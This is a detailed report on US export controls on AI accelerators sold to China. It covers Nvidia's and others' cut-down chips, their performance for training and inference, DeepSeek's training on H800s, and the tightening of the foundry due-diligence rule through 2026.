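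| Chip | Based on | Limit just above it | Score | Margin | Main reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Interconnect, 600 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 23% | Chip-to-chip links, 600 to 400 GB/s |
| H800 | H100 | Interconnect, 600 GB/s | 528 GB/s | 12% | Chip-to-chip links, 900 to 400 GB/s |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% | 8-bit speed, 1,979 to 296 trillion operations per second |
| L20 | L40 | PD, 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% | 8-bit speed, 362 to 239 trillion |
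| L2 | L4 | TPP, 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% | 8-bit speed, 242 to 193 trillion |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP, 4,800 (not for data centres) | About 4,700 | 2% | Tensor Cores, 512 to 456 |
| RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | TPP, 4,800 (not for data centres) | 4,750 | 1% | AI speed, by 29% |
| RTX Pro 6000D | RTX Pro 6000 | Memory bandwidth, 1,400 GB/s (reported) | 1,398 GB/s | 0.1% | Memory bandwidth, from 1,792 GB/s |

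The margins below the limits are much narrower after 2022, partly because the later limits applied to arithmetic and memory, which Nvidia can adjust in small steps and customers pay for directly.

### AMD and Intel

Nvidia's competitors had less success under the same limits. Patel and colleagues listed AMD's MI250X and MI300 and Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 among the chips that the October 2023 rule blocked.

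AMD prepared at least two reduced versions of its MI300 line for China. In early 2024, Commerce Department officials reportedly told the company that one of them, the MI309, was still too powerful to sell without a licence. The reports didn't give its TPP or density. AMD may have fitted the MI309 under the upper tier's limits but not the lower tier's, which would have let BIS require a licence application. AMD sold the MI308 to Chinese customers until April 2025, when the US government required a licence for both it and the H20.

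In 2024, Intel planned two China versions of Gaudi 3, its data-centre accelerator. The full chip performs 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 29,360. To get below 2,400, Intel would have had to remove 92% of the chip's arithmetic performance, even more than Nvidia took from the H100. Intel reportedly meant to keep all of the memory, as Nvidia did with the H20.

The limits also caught products not designed for AI in China. CSET compared chips' data sheets with the rule and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors, which are general-purpose processors rather than accelerators, appeared to need advance notification. In January 2026, BIS instead fitted new eligibility limits to existing chips. Tom's Hardware described these limits as a way to allow specific products, chiefly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under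 the limit of 21,000.

### How much a purpose-built design can recover

All of these products were existing chips with parts disabled or replaced. A company that designed a chip for the limits from the start could use the silicon differently. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton University computer architects Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) estimated how much it would gain. They describe their paper as the first study of how the rules affect chip design.

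Ning and Wentzlaff first worked out which features of a chip the rules restrict and which they leave free. They then searched through possible designs that comply, a method called design space exploration. The researcher varies features such as the number of cores or the speed of the memory, estimates how fast each version would run a given job, and looks for the best, without having to manufacture any of them. The Princeton group already had experience with such estimates. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompass, a tool for comparing hardware designs for running language models.

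Ning and Wentzlaff studied inference, which has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. It can use each weight it loads from memory for many words, so its speed usually depends on how fast it does arithmetic. In decoding, the chip produces the answer one fragment at a time and has to read the model's weights again for each fragment, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted device at prefill and 27% faster at decoding.

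The difference between the two results is expected under a rule that limits arithmetic but not memory. It also suggests that the H20 was not just a product of the parts Nvidia happened to have, since a search for compliant designs that wasn't limited to those parts also finds its largest gains where memory matters. But the estimates are for inference and are weak evidence about training.

Ning and Wentzlaff also looked at how well the regulators' measure, theoretical arithmetic speed, predicts performance. Among designs that met the same criteria, the range of speeds was up to 42.4 times narrower when the criteria combined performance figures with constraints on the chip's architecture than when they used theoretical arithmetic speed alone. A regulator who used such a combination could predict a permitted chip's performance much better.

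They propose using the same approach for gaming cards, instead of judging a chip by how a company markets it. Their architectural criteria would apply to all chips, and would let companies build gaming hardware that is inherently poor at AI. Nvidia has already done something similar with the RTX 5090D, though it had to slow down a design that is good at AI. The current rules also waste silicon. In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), a summary of a talk, Ning argues that the rules make chips more expensive to manufacture. This makes sense for the density limit, since a designer can meet it by using a larger die to do the same arithmetic.

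The 42.4-fold figure is the best case, and it describes designs that have not been adapted to the new criteria. Once a company knows the criteria, it will look for the fastest design that still qualifies, as Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023. A narrower spread would limit how much speed it could gain this way, which is probably the strongest argument for the proposal. However, BIS would have to understand chip architecture well enough to keep the criteria up to date.

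### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia maintains that it obeyed a published rule. BIS chose numerical limits, told companies how to calculate them, and required no licence for chips that scored below them. A company that wants to stay in a market worth billions of dollars will build the best product the law allows. On this view, a TPP of 2,368 is no more suspicious than one of 1,500, and if BIS considers a chip with 2,368 dangerous, it should set a lower limit. When *Fierce Electronics* asked Nvidia about the report on the H20, L20 and L2, a spokesman declined to comment.

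Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary from 2021 to 2025, judged chips by what they let buyers do. TweakTown's *US government restricts NVIDIA H800, A800 AI GPUs to China* reports that she said the October 2023 rule was meant to control access to computing power and so slow China's development of frontier models. That December, she warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit and it still let China do AI, she would control it the next day. A company that took her warning literally could not rely on the published limit.

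Later criticism in Congress went beyond chip design. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given extensive technical support to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to MeriTalk, he said this support had helped DeepSeek get high performance from its H800s. Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until BIS tightened the rule.

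The H20's score of 2,368 kept it within the chip limits but did not guarantee that every sale was lawful. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that pending H20 sales probably broke the separate rule on supercomputers. That rule covers less powerful chips if the exporter knows they are going into a Chinese machine above a certain size, which IFP put at roughly 2,700 H20s. Three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million. To stay within the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over some 500 separate data centres, which IFP considered implausible. Days later, the government cited the risk of supercomputer use when it imposed the licence requirement on the H20, though this was not a finding that Nvidia or its customers had broken the rule.

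Researchers disagree about whether circumvention continued after 2023. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the October 2023 limits as an apparent success that covered the relevant chips, after which smuggling replaced legal circumvention. Patel and colleagues use the word "circumvent" in the title of their report on the H20. The disagreement is largely about which chips are relevant. The chip that Nvidia could sell under the 2023 rule had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100, a large reduction if the aim is to hinder training, but no less memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference.

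The charge of circumvention fits the A800 and H800 better than the H20. Nvidia kept all of the AI computing power that had made the A100 and H100 worth restricting, and only slowed the links to other chips. With the H20, it cut most of the performance that BIS had chosen to measure. Nvidia followed the text of the rule in both cases, and BIS could have foreseen the result by asking which parts of an existing chip a manufacturer could turn off.

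## What the cut-down chips can still do

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. It can be far slower than the H100 or slightly faster, depending on how much arithmetic a job requires for each byte read from memory.

### Arithmetic and memory

A chip can read its memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a job takes. Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per byte at which both take equally long. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) puts this number at about 590 for the H100 and 74 for the H20. For jobs that need fewer than 74 operations per byte, the speed of both chips depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the H20's slow arithmetic hardly matters. Above 590, arithmetic limits both chips, and the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

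Training a large model usually takes a lot of arithmetic per byte read from memory, because the chip reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens (often words or parts of words). A developer can make up for slow arithmetic by using more chips, but then the chips have more results to exchange, so the links between them become the next bottleneck. Prefill, the processing of a user's prompt, also takes a lot of arithmetic per byte.

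By contrast, when a chip decodes (writes the answer) for one user, its speed depends mainly on how fast it can read memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits in the memory of either chip, which has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce each token. This takes 17.5 milliseconds at the H20's 4 terabytes per second and 20.9 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35, so the H20 can write at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes the H20 about half a millisecond, so doing it seven times faster would barely speed up decoding.

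### When an H20 beats an H100

In November 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. The H20 has about 19% more memory bandwidth, so the figure probably describes decoding, though the H20's larger memory may also contribute slightly. IFP later repeated the figure as the H20's advantage at inference in general, which is too broad.

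The H20's advantage depends first on how many users it serves at once. A commercial service groups users so the chip reads each weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. In the example above, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44. With 300 users, the H100 would be nearly seven times as fast.

In practice the H20 often keeps up for longer, because a chip also has to store and reread data about each conversation so far, called the key-value cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache of Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 2.6 gigabytes. After loading 70 gigabytes of weights, an H100 has room for three such conversations and an H20 for nine. The difference shrinks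 when a developer spreads the model over several chips, since the weights then fill less of each chip's memory.

Liu calculated theoretical limits for a larger case, a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 running on 16 H20s. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the chips do relatively little arithmetic for the data they read. In one common arrangement, they run out of memory at about 70 simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens, while arithmetic would not become the bottleneck until roughly 225. The H20s are much worse at prefill. At half their peak speed, all 16 need at least 256 milliseconds to process an 8,000-token prompt, compared with about 38 for 16 H100s. A user would barely notice the extra fifth of a second, but a company would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s to process the same volume of prompts.

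Which chip is cheaper also depends on the model's design. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, the Chinese AI developer StepFun (2025) compared the theoretical cost of decoding on several chips, assuming rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. At those prices, reading a byte from memory costs a third as much on the H20, but an arithmetic operation costs 2.7 times as much. For conversations of about 8,000 tokens, generating a million tokens with Alibaba's Qwen3 235B would cost about $0.14 on H800s and $0.08 on H20s. DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $0.07 on H800s and $0.16 on H20s. It costs more on the H20 because DeepSeek compressed the model's key-value cache so heavily that the chip does about 512 operations for each byte it reads from the cache, far more than the H20 can handle efficiently.

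This seems to contradict Liu, who found a similar DeepSeek model well suited to H20s. The results differ mainly because StepFun assumed enough simultaneous users to make reading the weights a negligible part of the work, while in Liu's example it is still a large part. So even for one model and one kind of job, the better chip can depend on the number of users.

The H20's lead does not extend to Nvidia's H200, which is faster at both prefill and decoding because it has the H100's arithmetic speed and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

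### How DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented large model trained on chips designed for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s with 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024.

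The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips are slower, and DeepSeek had to work around this. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network is divided into separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips constantly have to send tokens to one another, which made the slower links harder to work around. DeepSeek found that without special measures, communication would take about as long as computation.

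It responded in several ways:

- **Overlapping the two.** A scheduling method called DualPipe has each chip compute on one batch of data while another batch is in transit, which hides nearly all of the communication time.
- **Limiting traffic between servers.** Each server holds eight chips, and the links inside it are about three times as fast as those between servers. DeepSeek allowed each token to go to at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and the faster internal links then carry it to the right chips.
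- **Using 8-bit numbers.** DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. In tests on smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%.
- **Avoiding tensor parallelism.** This common technique splits individual multiplications across chips, which then have to exchange results very frequently. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to train without it.

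Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, wrote that communication under these measures occupied up to 20 of each chip's streaming multiprocessors, which could otherwise have done arithmetic. DeepSeek also fitted each server with eight fast network cards to compensate for the slower internal links. Still, if DeepSeek hid nearly all of the communication time, full-speed links would probably have made this run only modestly faster. The main effect of the limit on interconnect bandwidth seems to have been extra engineering work for DeepSeek.

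The number of chips may have been a more serious constraint. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues wrote that the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". By their estimate, training took about 250 billion operations per token, which comes to 3.7 × 10^24 operations for the main run, or about 4% of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

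DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and a rental price doesn't show what a company has to spend to own a cluster. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning using its separate R1 series of models, and the total doesn't appear to include their development either.

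SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. It estimates that the servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. These are outside estimates, and they cover trading, research and serving users as well as training, so they don't show what DeepSeek-V3 alone cost. But $5.6 million is a poor guide to what another company would have to spend to develop a comparable model from scratch.

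### Are hardware controls futile?

DeepSeek's case is weak evidence of what the H20 can do, because the H20's arithmetic is much slower. The main public example of training a large model on H20s comes from Gupta and colleagues, who argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that hardware-based export controls are futile.

Their central evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated in the project's documentation that it had trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues also examined the training code, which uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a form of direct data transfer that Nvidia offers only on data-centre products. These features are consistent with H20s, but equally with A100s and H100s, so the identification depends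 on Tencent's own statement.

Gupta and colleagues attribute Tencent's success to efficient software and the H20's large memory. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design to reduce computation, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library to divide the model's weights and other data used in training among many chips. They also found that Tencent researchers had used A100s and H100s for other models, so restricted chips were still reaching the company. They conclude that further hardware limits would not be enough to hold back Chinese AI. Instead, they want the US government to monitor Chinese software and train its own models on weaker hardware, to estimate what Chinese developers can achieve.

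The Tencent example shows that a developer can train a strong model on H20s, but doing so may take many chips or a long time. Gupta and colleagues describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, but according to the data sheets, it does the arithmetic used in AI at 15% of the H100's speed. A developer would need about 1,300 H20s to replace 1,000 H100s by the first figure, and about 6,700 by the second. Tencent did not disclose how long the training took, but IFP calculated that it would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to comply with the separate US rule on supercomputers.

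Developers with better chips can use the same software. Much of what Tencent used was American, including Microsoft's DeepSpeed and Google's 16-bit format. DeepSeek, in turn, has published its model weights and some of its most important software, including its tools for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts. American companies can use all of this on hardware that Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

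Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the only constraint. With the network cards in DeepSeek's cluster, the limit is 67 tokens per second for each user. With Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the limit is about 1,200. Nobody had tested the second figure, and the first reflects ordinary network cards that H100 clusters also use. But the calculation shows how much more a developer can get from the same model and software with a better system.

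DeepSeek's own statements also count against the claim that the controls are futile. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek still described computing power as its biggest constraint in a technical paper of December 2025. McGuire and IFP both favour strict controls, and neither can show how quickly Chinese developers would have advanced without them. Even so, DeepSeek would be unlikely to keep naming chips as its main problem if software had made them unimportant.

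Gupta and colleagues have a stronger case if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. A fixed hardware limit can delay a developer, but the delay shrinks as software improves.

### Reinforcement learning and agents

Since 2024, developers have also used more inference in training, which increases the value of the H20's memory bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference, and the model may write thousands of tokens before answering.

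IFP argued in April 2025 that the existing controls were written when inference played little part in developing frontier models. Developers had since begun to use it for reinforcement learning, writing synthetic training data, and letting finished models reason at length before answering. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 fit this account, since only about 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%, went to the final stage, which included reinforcement learning.

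Inference takes up roughly half the time or more in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts its share at 60% to 70% when developers train a model on human preferences, and gives memory bandwidth as the cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that generating rollouts, which is the inference step, takes about as long in practice as updating the weights. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the time a small model spent learning to fix software. Inference took 54%, updating the weights took 23%, and setting up the software it worked on took most of the rest. These shares do not apply to AI computing as a whole.

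A developer can generate rollouts on one type of chip and update the weights on another. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, tested this with H800s at $5.28 an hour and H20s at $1.85. Per dollar, the H20s were 2.72 times as efficient at generating rollouts, and the H800s were 3.12 times as efficient at updating the weights. Five H20s could not match one H800 at updating the weights. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of coordinating more chips, but five H20s together also have only three-quarters of an H800's arithmetic speed.

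H20s are a better choice than H800s for agents that write at length, but a worse one for agents that mostly read. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running a program, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Gao and colleagues, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about the same. On mathematics problems with few steps and long answers, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many short steps, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. A model spends more of its time on prefill in such a game, because after each step it has to process new information along with a growing history.

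The H20 may therefore be most valuable to a company that already has some stronger chips. For the same budget, Yan and colleagues got 31% to 50% more training done by combining H800s and H20s than with either alone. Their models had at most 14 billion weights, so the gain could be different for frontier models. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. Those with both could use the H20s to generate text and free their H800s for the arithmetic that the later limits were meant to restrict.

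## Limits on chips made abroad for Chinese designers

Chinese companies also design their own accelerators, and many have relied on foundries abroad, chiefly TSMC, to make them. BIS (2025), explaining its January 2025 rule for foundries, says it is extremely challenging to exceed the performance limits without American technology, software and tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC therefore needs a US licence to deliver a chip above the limits to a Chinese designer, even if no American company helped design it. Some Chinese designers have weakened their chips so that TSMC could keep making them, much as Nvidia weakened its own to keep selling them in China.

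### Redesigns by Chinese companies

The Chinese start-up Biren had to redesign its BR100 accelerator after October 2022. According to SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, the BR100 combines two dies that together perform 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The measure then in force multiplied that figure by the bit length, so the BR100 scored 2,048 × 8 = 16,384, slightly more than an H100. Its links to other chips carried 512 gigabytes per second and its host connection carried 128, for a total of 640, above the limit of 600 at the time.

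Biren reportedly cut its chip's total transfer rate by 10%, to 576 gigabytes per second, which put it 4% below the limit. The rule did not require Biren to reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (November 2022) relayed news of the cut from the Financial Times at about the time Nvidia announced the A800. Alibaba was also redesigning a chip, according to the same report.

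It was uncertain whether the cut was enough. An unnamed Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate. The BR100's two dies also exchange 896 gigabytes per second inside the package, and if officials had counted that traffic, both versions of the chip would have been over the limit. SemiAnalysis found a weakness in the arithmetic measure too, because the BR100's published speed assumes that it runs at a billion cycles per second, and a clock speed is easy to change. TSMC could not tell whether Biren's chips complied, and suspended its work for the company.

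Biren's change no longer helped a year later, when BIS dropped the interconnect condition. From then on, Chinese designers had to reduce arithmetic speed or performance density, as Nvidia did with the H20. Two Shanghai companies, Enflame and MetaX, which former AMD executives founded in 2020, sent TSMC weaker designs in late 2023, two people told Reuters. MetaX called its weaker chip the C280. By early 2024 it had run out of its best product, the C500. TSMC declined to discuss individual customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024).

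The two companies' later products suggest that a weaker design did not guarantee lasting access. TechInsights' *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) identified TSMC as the maker of the main die in a dismantled Enflame S60 card, but this does not establish whether the S60 was one of the weakened designs. Caixin Global's *China's MetaX Wins IPO Nod as AI Chipmakers Race to Go Public* (2025) reported that sanctions had halted production of MetaX's C500 and that the company was developing its successors, the C600 and C700, with a domestic supply chain.

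### Why foundries could not always recognise a controlled chip

Anyone can calculate an Nvidia chip's TPP from its data sheet, but a foundry that receives an order from a little-known designer may have only the customer's claims about what the chip can do. BIS found that contracts could forbid foundries from examining a customer's design files, and that performance was hard to determine from the files anyway.

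The foundry may not see the finished product either, because another company often does the packaging. Packaging means mounting one or more dies, sometimes with memory, in a case with electrical connections. The packaging company can combine several modest dies into a powerful accelerator.

In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a product as suspect, and investigate before shipping it, if it would contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later concluded that this threshold was too high, because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. It also described how a customer could get around the threshold by ordering a die with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and having a packager build it into a product above the limits.

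### TSMC's dies in Huawei processors

In late 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether TSMC had made AI chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company whose Ascend accelerators compete with Nvidia's. Huawei is on the Entity List of foreign organisations to which suppliers cannot send controlled goods without a licence. TSMC's direct customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched one in Huawei's Ascend 910B (The Japan Times, 2025).

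Analysts put the number of matching chips at nearly three million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025). In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), John Moolenaar used the same figure and described the customer as a Huawei shell company. Three million dies would make fewer than three million accelerators if Huawei put more than one in each. There is stronger evidence for where the dies came from than for how many there were. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart several samples of a later processor, the Ascend 910C, and concluded that TSMC had made their dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

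In April 2025, Reuters' sources said that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in sales. Actual fines can be much lower. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* compares the case with that of Seagate, which the government fined $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei $1.1 billion worth of hard drives. Commerce had taken no official action against TSMC when the possible penalty became public. In his December 2025 letter, Moolenaar praises the department for holding TSMC accountable, but that doesn't show that TSMC paid a fine.

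The US government had already acted against the supply route in January 2025, when it put Sophgo on the Entity List and BIS issued a rule changing what foundries must assume about their customers' chips.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

The foundry due diligence rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry or packager that wants to export an advanced logic chip has to presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the most restricted tier, and that its designer intends it for data centres. The second presumption keeps a customer from escaping the data-centre limits by calling the chip a gaming product. "Advanced" covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or newer processes, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. These include many chips that have nothing to do with AI, so the rule offers three ways to rebut the presumption.

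The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. A foundry may accept these designers' own statements about their chips. Designers from Taiwan and certain partner countries can count as "authorised" without being on the list, unless they or their ultimate parent are located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be paying too much or who names a freight company as the final destination.

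BIS meant authorised status to be temporary. Originally, designers had to apply for approval to keep the status after 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer that has applied can remain authorised for 180 days.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry can vouch for the chip itself, provided that it also does the packaging, outside Macau and the embargoed countries. It must attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (BIS's explanation does not mention 2028, but presumably means 35 billion to apply.)

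The third way is for an approved packager to make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the large packaging firms ASE and Amkor. These companies see the finished product, so they can catch a customer who plans to combine several innocuous dies.

### Designing under a transistor count

The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. It uses this figure even if the designer used fewer transistors. On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, 30 billion transistors correspond to 300 square millimetres of silicon.

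The method Nvidia used for the H20 therefore doesn't work against this test. Blowing fuses lowers a chip's TPP but doesn't change its die area or process, so a chip with most of its arithmetic units disabled has the same official transistor count as the full version. Leaving part of the die blank doesn't lower the count either. To get under the limit, a designer has to use a smaller die, put fewer dies in each package or choose an older process with larger transistors.

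The 30-billion-transistor limit gives designers a new threshold to stay under, much as 600 gigabytes per second did for Biren. A designer with a 45-billion-transistor accelerator could split it into two packages of 22.5 billion each and connect them on a circuit board. Each package would pass the test, but the two halves would communicate more slowly than they would inside one package, and the product would cost more to build.

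A chip below the transistor threshold must still stay within the performance limits to be legal to export. BIS considers it "very unlikely" that such a chip is an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of most orders, but transistor count does not track performance exactly. A data-centre die of 300 square millimetres reaches the most restricted tier at a TPP of 1,776, which gives it a density of 5.92. That TPP is about a ninth of the H100's. A customer could still obtain such a chip by understating its speed to the foundry, but the rule limits how powerful a chip can be obtained this way.

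### Doubts about enforcement

The foundry rule set out what foundries should presume about a chip, but its full effect depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed the worldwide licence requirement for such chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. TSMC still needed permission to supply a company with a Chinese parent, but it was no longer clear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer in a third country without carrying out the new checks. A foundry that skipped those checks might not discover who was behind an order.

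Alper reported for Reuters in August 2026 that not enforcing the one rule had created uncertainty about the other. Members of both parties had complained that summer about gaps in the controls on foundries. In June, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal with subsidiaries of Chinese firms that order custom chips from foundries, according to the Miami Herald. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in a July letter that a loophole related to the foundry rule "remains open today". Moolenaar then asked BIS to state that the rule was in force. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), he also asked it to create a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packagers.

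The number of chips that went through this gap, if any, is unknown. The reporting that Warren quoted said only that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing. But for about 18 months the government left foundries unsure whether they had to follow a rule meant to give them certainty about which orders they could accept.

### The November 2026 amendment

BIS changed the foundry rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips in overseas data centres. It formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement and restored the older one, which covers the country groups that include China and Russia. It also extended the older requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion.

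The amendment removes two of the three ways to rebut the presumption for designers in all these countries, as 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean trade paper *Electronic Times*. If a designer or its ultimate parent company is in one of the countries, neither the foundry nor an approved packager can clear its chip by attesting to the transistor count. The designer itself must have approved or authorised status. The article describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that divide a design to stay below the transistor threshold and have it made in Korea or Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes its aim more generally, as oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

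The January 2025 rule affects designers based in China most. It makes them ineligible for either approved or authorised status, so according to *Electronic Times* they now have no way to rebut the presumption. A foundry would need a licence to send them any advanced logic chip, even one with far fewer than 30 billion transistors and no use in AI. Sophgo's order would have required a licence under this rule whatever Sophgo had said about the chip. A start-up in Malaysia with no Chinese owners can apply for approval, but its foundry also needs a licence until the start-up is approved.

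이 says small designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations, and expects Korean companies to lose business as a result. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung.

For designers in the listed countries, BIS has replaced the transistor count with a test of location and ownership, and redesigning the chip does not change the result. Designers elsewhere can still use the transistor count. A company could still try to get around the test by setting up a subsidiary in an unlisted country and concealing who owns it. A foundry can calculate a transistor count from the die area and the process it runs, but to establish who ultimately owns a customer, it has to rely on company records and what the customer discloses.

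## How regulators tightened the limits, 2022 to April 2025

Between October 2022 and April 2025, the US government twice restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia announced its first compliant chip about a month after the first rule, and the government took a year to respond. Nvidia had samples of its next compliant chips about three weeks after the second rule, and the government took almost 18 months to respond.

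### The timing of each cycle

| Rule | Compliant chip | Chip appeared | Licence requirement began | Months on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Nvidia A800 | Early November 2022 | 23 October 2023 | About 11.5 |
| 7 October 2022 | Nvidia H800 | About March 2023 | 23 October 2023 | Almost 7 |
| 17 October 2023 | Nvidia H20 | Samples by 9 November 2023, deliveries by about March 2024 | 9 April 2025 | About 13 |
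| 17 October 2023 | AMD MI308 | Unclear | April 2025 | Unclear |

Some of these dates are approximate. The A800's time on sale is measured from its announcement, and the H800's time on sale is an estimate by IFP. The H20's is measured from the latest date reported for its delayed launch, which fits Nvidia's statement that the chip had been on the market for over a year. Nvidia may have had more time to prepare the A800 than the table shows, since the blog technology24foryou (2023) dates the first announcement of restrictions to September 2022.

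A compliant chip matters for longer than it is on sale, because a licence requirement stops new sales but not the use of chips already bought. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the H800 came under the licence requirement.

### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rules dropped interconnect bandwidth from the main limit. In the press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the bureau said it based this change on public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security.

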